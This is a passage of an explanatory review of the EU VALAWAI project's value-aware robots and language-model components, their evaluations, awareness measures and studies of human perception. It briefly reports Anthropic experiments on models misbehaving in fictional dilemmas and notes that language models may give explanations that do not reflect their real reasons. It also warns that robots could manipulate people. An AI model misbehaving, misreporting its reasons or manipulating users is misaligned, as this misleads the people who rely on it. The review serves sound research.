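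These figures probably make the models look worse than they were, because people disagreed too. For a picture of a dog vomiting on the carpet, the most common human answer, which was used as the standard, was that the dog was sick, but only 5 of the 14 annotators gave it. For a picture of a family sitting apart in silence with their phones, the most common human answer was that the image looked deformed, so a model's answer about the silence would have been marked wrong.

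The researchers judged the models' answers more sensible or more aware than the standard in 30% of the mismatches. For example, most annotators who saw a woman on the bathroom floor mentioned only her or her position, while most models expressed concern for her health. Counting such answers as correct would raise the models' average from 32% to about 52%. Scoring each annotator against the other thirteen would have provided a human score to compare with the models' scores.

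Both studies tested models that are now outdated, so their scores don't show how a robot built in late 2026 would behave. No one seems to have published a repeat on newer models with the same scenarios or pictures. *RobotValues* (2026), by other researchers, addresses a harder problem by evaluating household robots when human values conflict. The Ghent team had deliberately left moral dilemmas out of its scenarios.

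### How the released software produces a reply

The robot components in VALAWAI's toolbox form a chain:

1. The Furhat Interface turns speech into text. Alternatively, a person types into the Text Interface.
2. The LLM Dialogue Manager, in C1, receives the text. LLM Reflection, in C2, also receives messages from the dialogue.
3. LLM Reflection considers the dialogue in the light of a list of values and writes a short comment. In the flat, this might be "The clinic appointment is private, so don't mention it to visitors."
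4. The dialogue manager's language model chooses a reply using the conversation so far, the latest message and any reflections it has received.
5. The interface speaks or displays the reply.

The reflection is therefore supposed to change what the robot says. VALAWAI's *LLM Reflection* defines it as a text "used to control other components", and according to VALAWAI's *LLM dialogue manager*, the component differs from other dialogue managers because it can accept such texts. "Control" is a strong word, since a language model may not follow advice in its prompt.

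C2 components have no veto, which could be a serious problem for discretion because the robot might mention the clinic while LLM Reflection is still generating its warning. The original plan included a check while the robot was formulating its reply, which would avoid this problem.

The chain also falls short on the first requirement on the list, knowing who is asking. According to VALAWAI's *Furhat Interface*, the component uses neither the robot's camera nor its face recognition, and the developer can set an identifier for "the participant in the dialogue". As described, the rest of the system would have no way to tell a visitor from a resident unless the person introduced themselves. None of the components stores facts about the household or its relationships, so a developer would have to add those too.

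The list of values is a fixed text in the component's settings. VALAWAI gives "do not smoke in the house" as an example of how people express values at home. In the project's terms this is a norm, because it forbids an action. The value behind it might be health, or a dislike of the smell. If a visitor asks to use an electronic cigarette, the right answer may depend on which of these is the reason for the rule, and a robot that has only the rule lacks that information.

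### Does naming a value change the reply?

No public study seems to compare this robot with and without its reflections. CORDIS lists a deliverable on social robots that covers user studies of perception, trust and "evaluation in complex real world scenarios", but the description does not mention such a comparison. DeepSync reports that a VALAWAI robot installation at the 2025 Venice Biennale engaged hundreds of thousands of visitors, but the exhibition had no control group.

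The nearest thing to a test involved text alone. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, had a language model called Wizard-Vicuna continue 1,000 everyday dialogues. One prompt asked only for a short response. The other asked for a short response that aligns with a named value, and the researchers ran it for each of the ten values in Schwartz's theory. A second model judged whether the end of the dialogue expressed the value before and after the new reply. The score for each value was:

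Score = gained + kept − lost − ½ × (absent before and after)

With the prompt that named benevolence, 418 dialogues gained the value, 361 kept it, 12 lost it and 209 never had it. Each dialogue that never had the value subtracts half a point, so the score is 418 + 361 − 12 − 104.5 = 662.5. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible result for these dialogues and 1 the best, that is 0.80, compared with 0.61 for the plain prompt. Across all ten values, naming the value raised the average on this scale from 0.57 to 0.83. Self-direction gained the most, from 0.39 to 0.85, and conformity the least, from 0.44 to 0.54.

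This is decent evidence that naming a value in a prompt affects a model's words, which LLM Reflection depends on. But the judging model was only moderately accurate, with an average F1 score of 0.66 on a standard measure of classification from 0 to 1. It also judged whether a reply expressed a value, not whether the reply served that value. A reply that professed concern for security and then revealed where the safe was might well count as a success for security. And because each prompt named a single value, the experiment did not cover the conflicts between values that make discretion difficult.

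Outside the project, Saveur, Axelsson and colleagues (2024) compared a value-aware dialogue with a baseline in *Memory with Meaning*. They found that people in the value-aware condition were more likely to agree, after reflection, with the robot's representation of their values. They also found that people prioritise different values in different contexts, which counts against giving a robot one fixed list.

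A similar test of VALAWAI's chain would need few resources. Researchers could give the robot 50 facts about a household, have residents and visitors ask about them, and run each conversation with reflections switched on and off. They would have to count both secrets told to the wrong person and answers withheld from the right one, because a robot that never answered would avoid the first error completely.

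### A robot that only seemed aware

Another experiment compared a value-aware robot with one that lacked value awareness, but the difference was scripted. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) seated 17 students and researchers at Ghent, one at a time, between two Furhat robots. In each of 21 trials, the participant chose which of two words better described a set of pictures, heard the robots' choices, and could then change the answer. The robots also took turns describing pictures. The "Value-Aware" robot connected them to human life, saying of a parent and child that "it is wonderful to have someone taking care of you", while the other said it liked the pastel colours.

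Participants could tell which robot was supposed to be value-aware. They looked at it more and rated it as more loyal, but their choices showed no clear preference for its advice. When both robots disagreed with a participant, the participant changed their answer about a quarter of the time and took longer to decide.

Pusceddu and colleagues had programmed the robots' behaviour in advance, so neither robot was aware of any value. Yet a few warm sentences were enough to make one robot seem more committed to the group than the other, so users' impressions are poor evidence that a robot is value-aware. The researchers point out that robots could use their influence to manipulate people, but also suggest that a dissenting robot could make someone reconsider before falling for a scam.

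### A vacuum cleaner that decides when to clean

The most recent robot does make its own decisions. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme, 2026), GPT-4o directs a TurtleBot 4, a research robot built on the chassis of a robot vacuum cleaner. The robot drives around as if vacuuming but does not clean.

The robot turns on the spot and takes ten pictures covering half the room. GPT-4o identifies people, pets and activities in them, then reasons step by step about the values involved, the time of day and the consequences of each option. Based on this, it chooses to observe, clean or return to the charger, and writes the user a short explanation. The robot keeps taking pictures while it cleans so that the model can interrupt the cleaning if it might violate a value.

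The researchers tried it in three situations in a living room:

- When someone was watching a film, it put off cleaning because of the noise.
- When the same person was looking at a phone with no film playing, it decided to clean, reasoning that using a phone doesn't require silence.
- When a dog was moving about nearby, it decided against cleaning because the dog might get hurt or be frightened.

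All three decisions are sensible, and in each case the robot's action followed from reasoning about people's or animals' interests. In that sense it acts on values, and it does so in a real room, whereas the contractualist cleaner Sweepy exists only in simulation.

It is less clear how much the instructions about values contributed. The prompt calls the robot "a value-aware vacuum cleaner" and tells it to respect the homeowner's values, but the researchers did not report a run without these words. GPT-4o might have made the same decisions about the film and the dog if the prompt had only asked whether this was a good time to vacuum. The researchers also did not measure how often the robot makes the same decision in the same situation, although they warn that language models can be inconsistent.

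The prompt does not specify the homeowner's values either, so the model has to rely on what most people would want. For now, the robot would treat a flatmate who hates dust the same as one who hates noise. Abbo and colleagues suggest that users could later state their habits and preferences by voice or text.

The young Italians in the focus groups had asked that no data leave the home, but the robot relies on a model run by OpenAI to interpret pictures of the living room. The researchers acknowledge this problem and suggest using models that run locally. They also tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at greater length before answering, but rejected them because of the delay.

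The robot does not demonstrate VALAWAI's architecture. It runs on ROS 2, which the project has proposed as an alternative to the MOV, but a single program handles the decisions. The paper describes no C2 component that monitors or corrects those decisions, so there is no separate check on GPT-4o's errors in judging a situation.

### A list of values or a model of them?

All of these robots and models work with values as text, whereas the project's mathematicians define values through taxonomies and equations. The robot researchers chose text deliberately. VALAWAI argues that values at home are simple and the stakes low, while the situations are too varied for a strict reasoning system. In their study of language models, Abbo and colleagues wrote that defining sets of values and mapping them onto real-world events would take "colossal theoretical work" and impose an "unmanageable technical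 burden". This is a fundamental objection by the project's own researchers to much of VALAWAI's formal research.

They are probably right about conversation. The alignment formula needs a simulation and an equation for each value, and nobody is going to write these for every question a visitor might ask. A language model with a list of values can respond to any of those questions.

But a value system also includes the relative importance of its values, which a list leaves out. If the list contains both honesty and privacy, which one prevails when the visitor asks about Thursday depends on the language model, and may change if the visitor rephrases the question. The stakes can be high even at home, because the visitor could be a violent former partner who wants to know when the flatmate will be alone.

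Explanation is the other weak point. A language model readily produces explanations of its choices, but Abbo and colleagues call this a "semblance of explainability" because the model generates plausible text rather than an account of the calculations behind its answer. The vacuum cleaner does slightly better because its reasoning comes before the decision and feeds into it, but that does not prove that the stated reason determined the decision.

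In their 2025 research plan, Abbo and Belpaeme propose to start with values written as text. They say a formal model is "under consideration" because it would make the robot's reasoning more structured and easier to interpret. They cite the alignment work of Sierra and colleagues as a possible basis for the model, but do not explain how the two would fit together.

One way would be to have a language model turn the conversation into facts, a formal model make the decision, and the language model put that decision into words. The argumentation framework with the secret cigarette, which Abbo and Belpaeme developed with Luis Marcos-Vidal, looks well suited to making the decision. For the clinic appointment, it would weigh the flatmate's privacy against the visitor's interest in knowing, and could record which reason outweighed the other.

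The language model could still get the facts wrong. If it wrongly reported that the flatmate had consented, the framework would drop the privacy argument and might tell the visitor about the clinic. But the mistake would appear as a false statement in a short list, where the flatmate could find and correct it. The project has not published a robot that works this way. The vacuum cleaner of 2026 still relies on text alone, and the toolbox documentation describes no connection between LLM Reflection and the calculators alongside it in C2.

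## How could anyone tell whether a system is value-aware?

A robot that keeps a secret may be weighing privacy against other values, following a fixed rule, or imitating polite people in its training data. Its behaviour can look the same in all three cases. The VALAWAI team holds that awareness depends on a system's design and process as well as its output, so it needed ways to examine how a system works internally.

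The progress report on CORDIS lists five measures. Two track how much information the components of a system take from one another. A third is the alignment score for norms, which rates rules rather than the systems that follow them. The fourth uses large language models to assess values in social robots, and the fifth is based on asking users whether a system seems value-aware. The report sets no minimum score for a system.

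### Measuring what one component takes from another

Prevedello, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues, in *Notes on Measures for Information Access in Neuroscience and AI Systems* (2024), borrow a distinction from the philosopher Ned Block. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, while access-consciousness concerns information that a system can use to reason and to control what it does and says. They deal only with access, and look for it in three kinds of connection:

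- Structural connectivity is where information can flow. Nobody has fully mapped it in the brain, but the designers of an AI system usually know it.
- Functional connectivity is where a component actually uses the information it receives.
- Operational connectivity is the path that a single input takes as it activates one component after another.

For functional connectivity they propose conditional mutual information (CMI), which builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, two separate fair coins have 2 bits between them, and a coin with two heads has none. If H stands for entropy, the CMI of X and Y given Z is:

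I(X; Y | Z) = [H(Y, Z) − H(Z)] − [H(X, Y, Z) − H(X, Z)]

The first bracket is the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known, and the second is what remains once X is known too. The difference is how much X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. Suppose the flatmates' hall has a switch at each end, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this relation XOR, or "exclusive or". Let X and Z be the switches, each up half the time independently of the other, and let Y be the light.

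Someone who sees only switch X learns nothing about the light, because the light is on half the time either way. The ordinary mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Each pair has an entropy of 2 bits, and so do all three together, because any two determine the third. The CMI is therefore (2 − 1) − (2 − 2) = 1 bit. Once Z is known, X determines whether the light is on, a dependence that a simple correlation between X and the light would miss.

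Prevedello and colleagues tested the measure on the toolbox's chain for Twitter posts, to see how much information the component that scores a post takes from the moral detector beyond what the topic detector already supplies. They ran 171,067 tweets through the chain and calculated the CMI in 171 batches of 1,000. They varied the weight of moral similarity in the score (λ), added different amounts of noise to the moral labels, and simulated three users with increasingly one-sided moral preferences.

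The CMI was zero when λ was 0 and the scorer ignored morals. It rose with λ and fell as the labels became noisier. When there was little noise, it was higher for users with more one-sided preferences. It peaked at λ = 1, where the scorer ignores topics. The researchers call that setting "quite unreasonable" and suggest 0.5 or 0.7, where the CMI is only slightly lower.

The rise with λ is suspicious because CMI does not measure weight. Suppose moral similarity and topic similarity are each 0 or 1, like the switches. Anyone who knows the topic similarity can work out the moral similarity from the score, whether λ is 0.1 or 0.7, so the CMI is 1 bit in both cases. The same reasoning applies to the simulation, where the topic labels carried almost no noise. The reported rise probably comes from the estimation method, which smooths the data and blurs small effects on the score. Each estimate also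 had to cover 26 topic numbers, six moral numbers and a score from only 1,000 tweets, and the researchers note that such estimates get harder as the number of variables grows. Choosing λ from these results would be unwise.

### Why information flow is not reasoning

Suppose two household robots each have a component that labels half of all facts "private" and the other half "not private". The first robot tells visitors only the facts that aren't private, and the second tells them only the private ones. The label fully determines what each robot does, so both get a CMI of 1 bit. The measure therefore can't distinguish a robot that respects a value from one that systematically violates it.

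The CMI also does not depend on what a label means. If a faulty component produced the word "private" at random and the robot obeyed it, the CMI would again be 1 bit. A high score does not show that the robot compared privacy with anything else, since a one-line rule would produce the same score.

The measure can also miss a real influence. If two components always give the same label and the robot uses only one of them, the CMI for that one is zero, because the other already supplies the information. This could easily happen with tweets about immigration, where topics, slogans and moral labels tend to go together.

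Prevedello and colleagues write that they examined access and left out how a system processes the content it receives. CMI is best seen as a check on how the system's parts are connected. A value detector with a CMI of zero may be useless to the rest of the system, but a high CMI doesn't show that the system reasons about values.

A more direct test is to change the label from "private" to "not private", keep everything else the same, and watch what the robot does. This shows whether the label matters and in which direction, without an estimate of entropy. The researchers distinguish their measure from causal ones partly because it is often impossible to intervene in a system and see what changes. That is a real obstacle with brains, but hardly with software. In VALAWAI's toolbox, for example, a single message can disable a connection.

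The researchers did not test operational connectivity. They suggest it could reveal a loop in which the same components keep passing an unresolved conflict back and forth. But operational connectivity only makes sense for systems whose components switch on and off unpredictably, and the chain for tweets goes through the same four steps every time.

### Six conditions for awareness

Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues, in *Towards a Definition of Awareness for Embodied AI* (2024), took a different route and wrote a checklist. Embodied AI means AI with a body or sensors of its own, such as a robot or a self-driving car. They argue that one should never call such a system simply "aware", only aware of some particular thing, X. It has to meet six conditions, which the table applies to privacy and the flatmate's clinic appointment:

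| Condition | The system must | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Obtain information about X from sensors, memory and predictions | Recall who mentioned the clinic and foresee who might hear |
| Attention | Focus on X and filter out distractions | Notice the visitor in the room, not the music |
| Integration | Combine the information into one model | Connect the visitor, the secret and the lack of consent |
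| Action | Change its behaviour or its surroundings | Leave the clinic out of its reply |
| Coherence | Decide consistently with its present and past actions | Treat the next visitor's question alike |
| Explainability | Justify its decisions with verifiable data | Cite the missing consent that it really relied on |

The last condition is the strictest for robots that run on language models. Abbo and colleagues require the robot to give the true motives behind a decision, and they rule out explanations that a language model makes up afterwards. Nobody has yet shown that the Ghent vacuum cleaner meets this condition.

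Simple machines can meet this definition more easily. A thermostat might average two sensors, ignore the one by the oven during cooking, keep a log, and predict how fast the room will cool. It could truthfully report that it turned on the heating because the room was at 18 degrees and the target was 20. By this definition, it is arguably aware of the temperature. The researchers might accept that, because they deliberately chose a modest notion of awareness and say they are not trying to build consciousness.

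Values are harder to fit into the scheme. Most of the paper's examples concern physical surroundings, such as obstacles, sensors in the dark and a police car approaching from behind. Unlike information about an obstacle, information about fairness can't be identified without knowing what the people concerned mean by fairness, so someone has to supply a value semantics before the checklist can be applied to a value.

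One can also question whether explanation belongs on the list. Abbo and colleagues argue that a system that can't give reasons for its actions is not truly aware, because it lacks transparency and people can't understand or trust it. That is a good reason to want explanations, but a guide dog that stops at the kerb for a car has noticed it, even though the dog can't explain why it stopped. The example doesn't refute the definition, which covers only machines, but it suggests that explainability is an extra safety requirement rather than part of noticing something.

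The six conditions also have no thresholds. A robot that treats similar visitors alike in 80% of cases might pass or fail on coherence, depending on who is judging. A general framework for evaluating awareness in artificial systems, published in January 2026, instead uses several dimensions tied to a system's abilities and domain. A profile across such dimensions would probably suit value awareness better than a yes-or-no answer. Abbo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition has little empirical support so far.

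### Pictures of 162 values

In *AwarePrompt* (2024), a third group, Ciupinska, Marchesi and colleagues, made test material by using an image generator to illustrate 162 words. They hoped to study what happens in the brain when a person becomes aware of a value.

The researchers took the words from ValueNet, a dataset for dialogue systems. They gave each word and its Oxford Dictionary definition to the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Early pictures looked like old engravings, contained lettering or were too chaotic, so the researchers added a list of things to avoid. They then produced three pictures per word.

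Thirty-six Italian speakers took part online. Each saw 54 sets of three pictures, and 12 people judged each set. They had up to a minute to think of the word the pictures represented. They typed it in and rated how suddenly it had come to them, how confident they were and how far they had rethought its meaning. After the program displayed the right answer, they reported whether they had felt an "aha" moment and rated how well the pictures represented the word.

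Participants got the word right 15% of the time, and recognised only 17 of the 162 sets in more than half of trials. The ratings were more favourable, with 85 sets scoring above the midpoint of 3 on a five-point scale. Ciupinska and colleagues admit that their prompt did not produce pictures in which people could objectively recognise the values. They nevertheless report "promising match rates" in their abstract, and their summary table lists an accuracy of 63%, which is the average for the 17 best sets alone.

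The low figure is partly due to the scoring, which counted synonyms as wrong. The researchers planned to check how often that happened. But the ratings are biased upward because people gave them after seeing the answer, and it is much easier to see wisdom in a picture of an old man with a book after being told to look for it.

The researchers selected 76 sets for a later experiment with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They wanted sets that produced an "aha" feeling. But participants reported that feeling after the answer appeared, so for many of these pictures the experiment might record a reaction to the caption. The selection also includes "exercise", "antiquity", "parents" and "rich", which are not obviously values.

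AwarePrompt is therefore a pilot study whose material did not pass the study's own recognition test. It also measures people, so a successful version could help locate the moment when a person grasps that a scene is about mercy. Deciding whether a robot grasps this would take a further argument.

### Do stories about robots change how people judge them?

The project's psychologists also studied what makes people see a machine as a moral agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Someone who says that the vacuum cleaner "wants" to get under the sofa is taking that stance.

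The publications on CORDIS include several studies of this question by Ziggy O'Reilly, Serena Marchesi and Agnieszka Wykowska. One gives its main result in its title, *Moral Narratives of Robots Increase the Likelihood of Adopting the Intentional Stance*.

O'Reilly and colleagues used short stories about side effects in their experiments. In the standard version, which philosophers devised for human characters, someone pursues a goal knowing that it will also help or harm others, but doesn't care about that effect. People tend to call the harm intentional but not the help. The researchers told such stories about a human and about the humanoid robot iCub. Participants had first either read a description of iCub or seen pictures of it.

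The usual pattern appeared for the human, but for the robot, the outcome made no difference to whether people called the act intentional. However, people who had read about iCub held it more responsible for harm than for help, much as they did the human, while those who had seen pictures of it did not. People can thus blame a robot for an outcome without being more willing to say that it meant to cause it.

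The researchers then removed the words describing what the character thought or wanted, and the pattern for intention reversed. People rated good outcomes as more intentional than bad ones, for both the human and the robot, and gave more praise than blame. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that people fall back on charitable explanations when no state of mind is mentioned.

These results matter for the project's fifth measure, users' perception of value awareness. If a manual says that a robot "wants to protect your privacy", people may well credit it with intentions that they would not infer from "the robot withholds data marked private", even if the software is the same. O'Reilly and colleagues also examined how people justify holding a humanoid robot responsible, which Wykowska discussed in a talk listed on Aarhus University's *Responsibility and Moral Standing*. Knowing people's reasons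 is useful because "it caused the damage" and "it knew what it was doing" are very different grounds for blame.

Work from outside the project suggests the same. *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* (2025) reports that emotional information about a robot can make it seem more intentional, both in people's ratings and in the brain's automatic processing of its face. It warns that people may then hold the robot responsible for harm, leaving no human accountable.

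A more recent VALAWAI experiment is a first step toward comparing humans with robots. In *When I Choose for You* (2025), Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska had 20 people sit beside a research assistant who faced 42 moral dilemmas and asked each time, "What should I do?" In one, a dying patient asks whether they are getting better. The participant chooses between telling the truth, which the researchers class as following a rule, and telling a comforting lie, which they class as seeking the best outcome.

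Participants followed rules more often in dilemmas about personal relationships than in those that set truth against compassion. The estimated odds were about 16 times as high, but with so few people the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to more than 200. Participants also took about 44% longer over dilemmas about life and death. Both effects are barely statistically significant, and neither would be significant after a standard correction for comparing six types of dilemma with the seventh. Wiedemann and colleagues describe the data as preliminary. They expect people to favour outcomes over rules when a robot takes the assistant's place, but had not yet tested this.

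### Seeming value-aware

The project's aims conflict on how people should perceive AI systems. The consortium warns in its progress report that users credit these systems with value awareness they don't have. Yet one of its deliverables on CORDIS is a report on how to encourage people to see AI systems as moral agents. The EU's original call similarly suggested, according to Della Santina and colleagues, that robots that appear "aware" could help win people's trust.

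A strategy that makes a system look value-aware when it isn't will worsen the confusion the consortium warns about. The Ghent experiment with two scripted robots has already shown how easily a system can appear value-aware.

Users' perceptions are still worth measuring, provided that someone compares them with the system's performance. Suppose users expect the household robot to keep a secret in 90% of cases and it does so in 60%. The gap of 30 percentage points measures misplaced trust, and a good design would shrink it. Making the robot friendlier might raise users' expectations without changing how often it keeps secrets.

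### Is training on good examples really not enough?

VALAWAI's case for an explicit values layer depends on the premise that aligning a model with curated data is not enough. The obvious test is to compare a trained model with and without such a layer. No public VALAWAI study seems to include this comparison, and none of the publications or deliverables listed on CORDIS mentions it in the title.

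Abbo and Belpaeme came closest when they compared a plain prompt with one that named a value. They gave both prompts to the same language model, and no separate component checked the replies, so their experiment tested steering a trained model. If anything, it slightly weakens the case for a layer, because a few words in the prompt changed the replies without any new architecture. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared an explicit value model with a neural network, but their comparison is less relevant because neither program had to act on values.

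More direct evidence about training comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026), which reports experiments by Anthropic on older versions of its Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the score on that test but did not improve results in separate audits.

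This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of VALAWAI's premise, in which curated examples teach a model only to imitate them. All of this training used curated data, yet some of it carried over to very different situations, and the content of the data made a large difference.

A weaker version of the premise still holds. Lindsey (December 2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general tendency is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns methods that worked in particular experiments. Together they suggest that training on values can work, but nobody should rely on it without checking.

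Poor generalisation in trained models does not show that an explicit layer would generalise better. VALAWAI's layer also depends on curated data. Its detector of moral concerns was trained on hand-labelled tweets, and its reflection component is a language model that somebody else trained. The hand-written parts, such as the list of values or the rules for autonomy, can fail in situations nobody anticipated.

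### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would start from one language model and build five versions of it:

| Version | Training on values | Added layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | Yes | None |
| C | No | Reflects on stated values |
| D | Yes | Reflects on stated values |
| E | No | Asks the model to reconsider, without mentioning values |

Version E is needed because a layer gives the model a second pass over its answer, which may help regardless of what the layer contains. Only an advantage of C over E would show that the values matter. The training in B would also have to be good, since after Kutasov and colleagues' results, beating a model trained on a few narrow examples would prove little. The researchers should also put similar amounts of computing and human effort into B and C.

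The test cases should include situations that neither the trainers nor the people who wrote the layer had in mind, and some in which two values conflict. They should also include changes, such as a night-shift nurse moving into the flat. A developer can then edit the list of values in C in a minute, whereas B might need new training or at least a new prompt. An explicit layer has its best chance of showing an advantage when such changes occur, but VALAWAI has not tested this.

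The project claims that its systems act for the reasons they give, so researchers need to test that claim as well as count good decisions. If a system says that it kept quiet to protect privacy, the researchers should tell it that the flatmate has agreed to share the information, change nothing else, and see whether it now answers. A system whose decisions do not follow its stated reasons fails the test, however well it behaves. For trained models, internal activity may also become usable as evidence. Lindsey reports progress in translating this activity into text, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

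The test would also have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of bad decisions from 10% to 5%, researchers need about 430 independent conversations for each version. A program can run that many text conversations overnight, but judging them takes longer. The judges should include the people whose values are at stake, and no judge should know which version they are rating.

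If C did better than B on the unfamiliar cases, that would support the project's premise. If D did no better than B, a hospital or robot maker would have little reason to add the layer to improve decisions, though it might still want one that keeps an accurate record of reasons.
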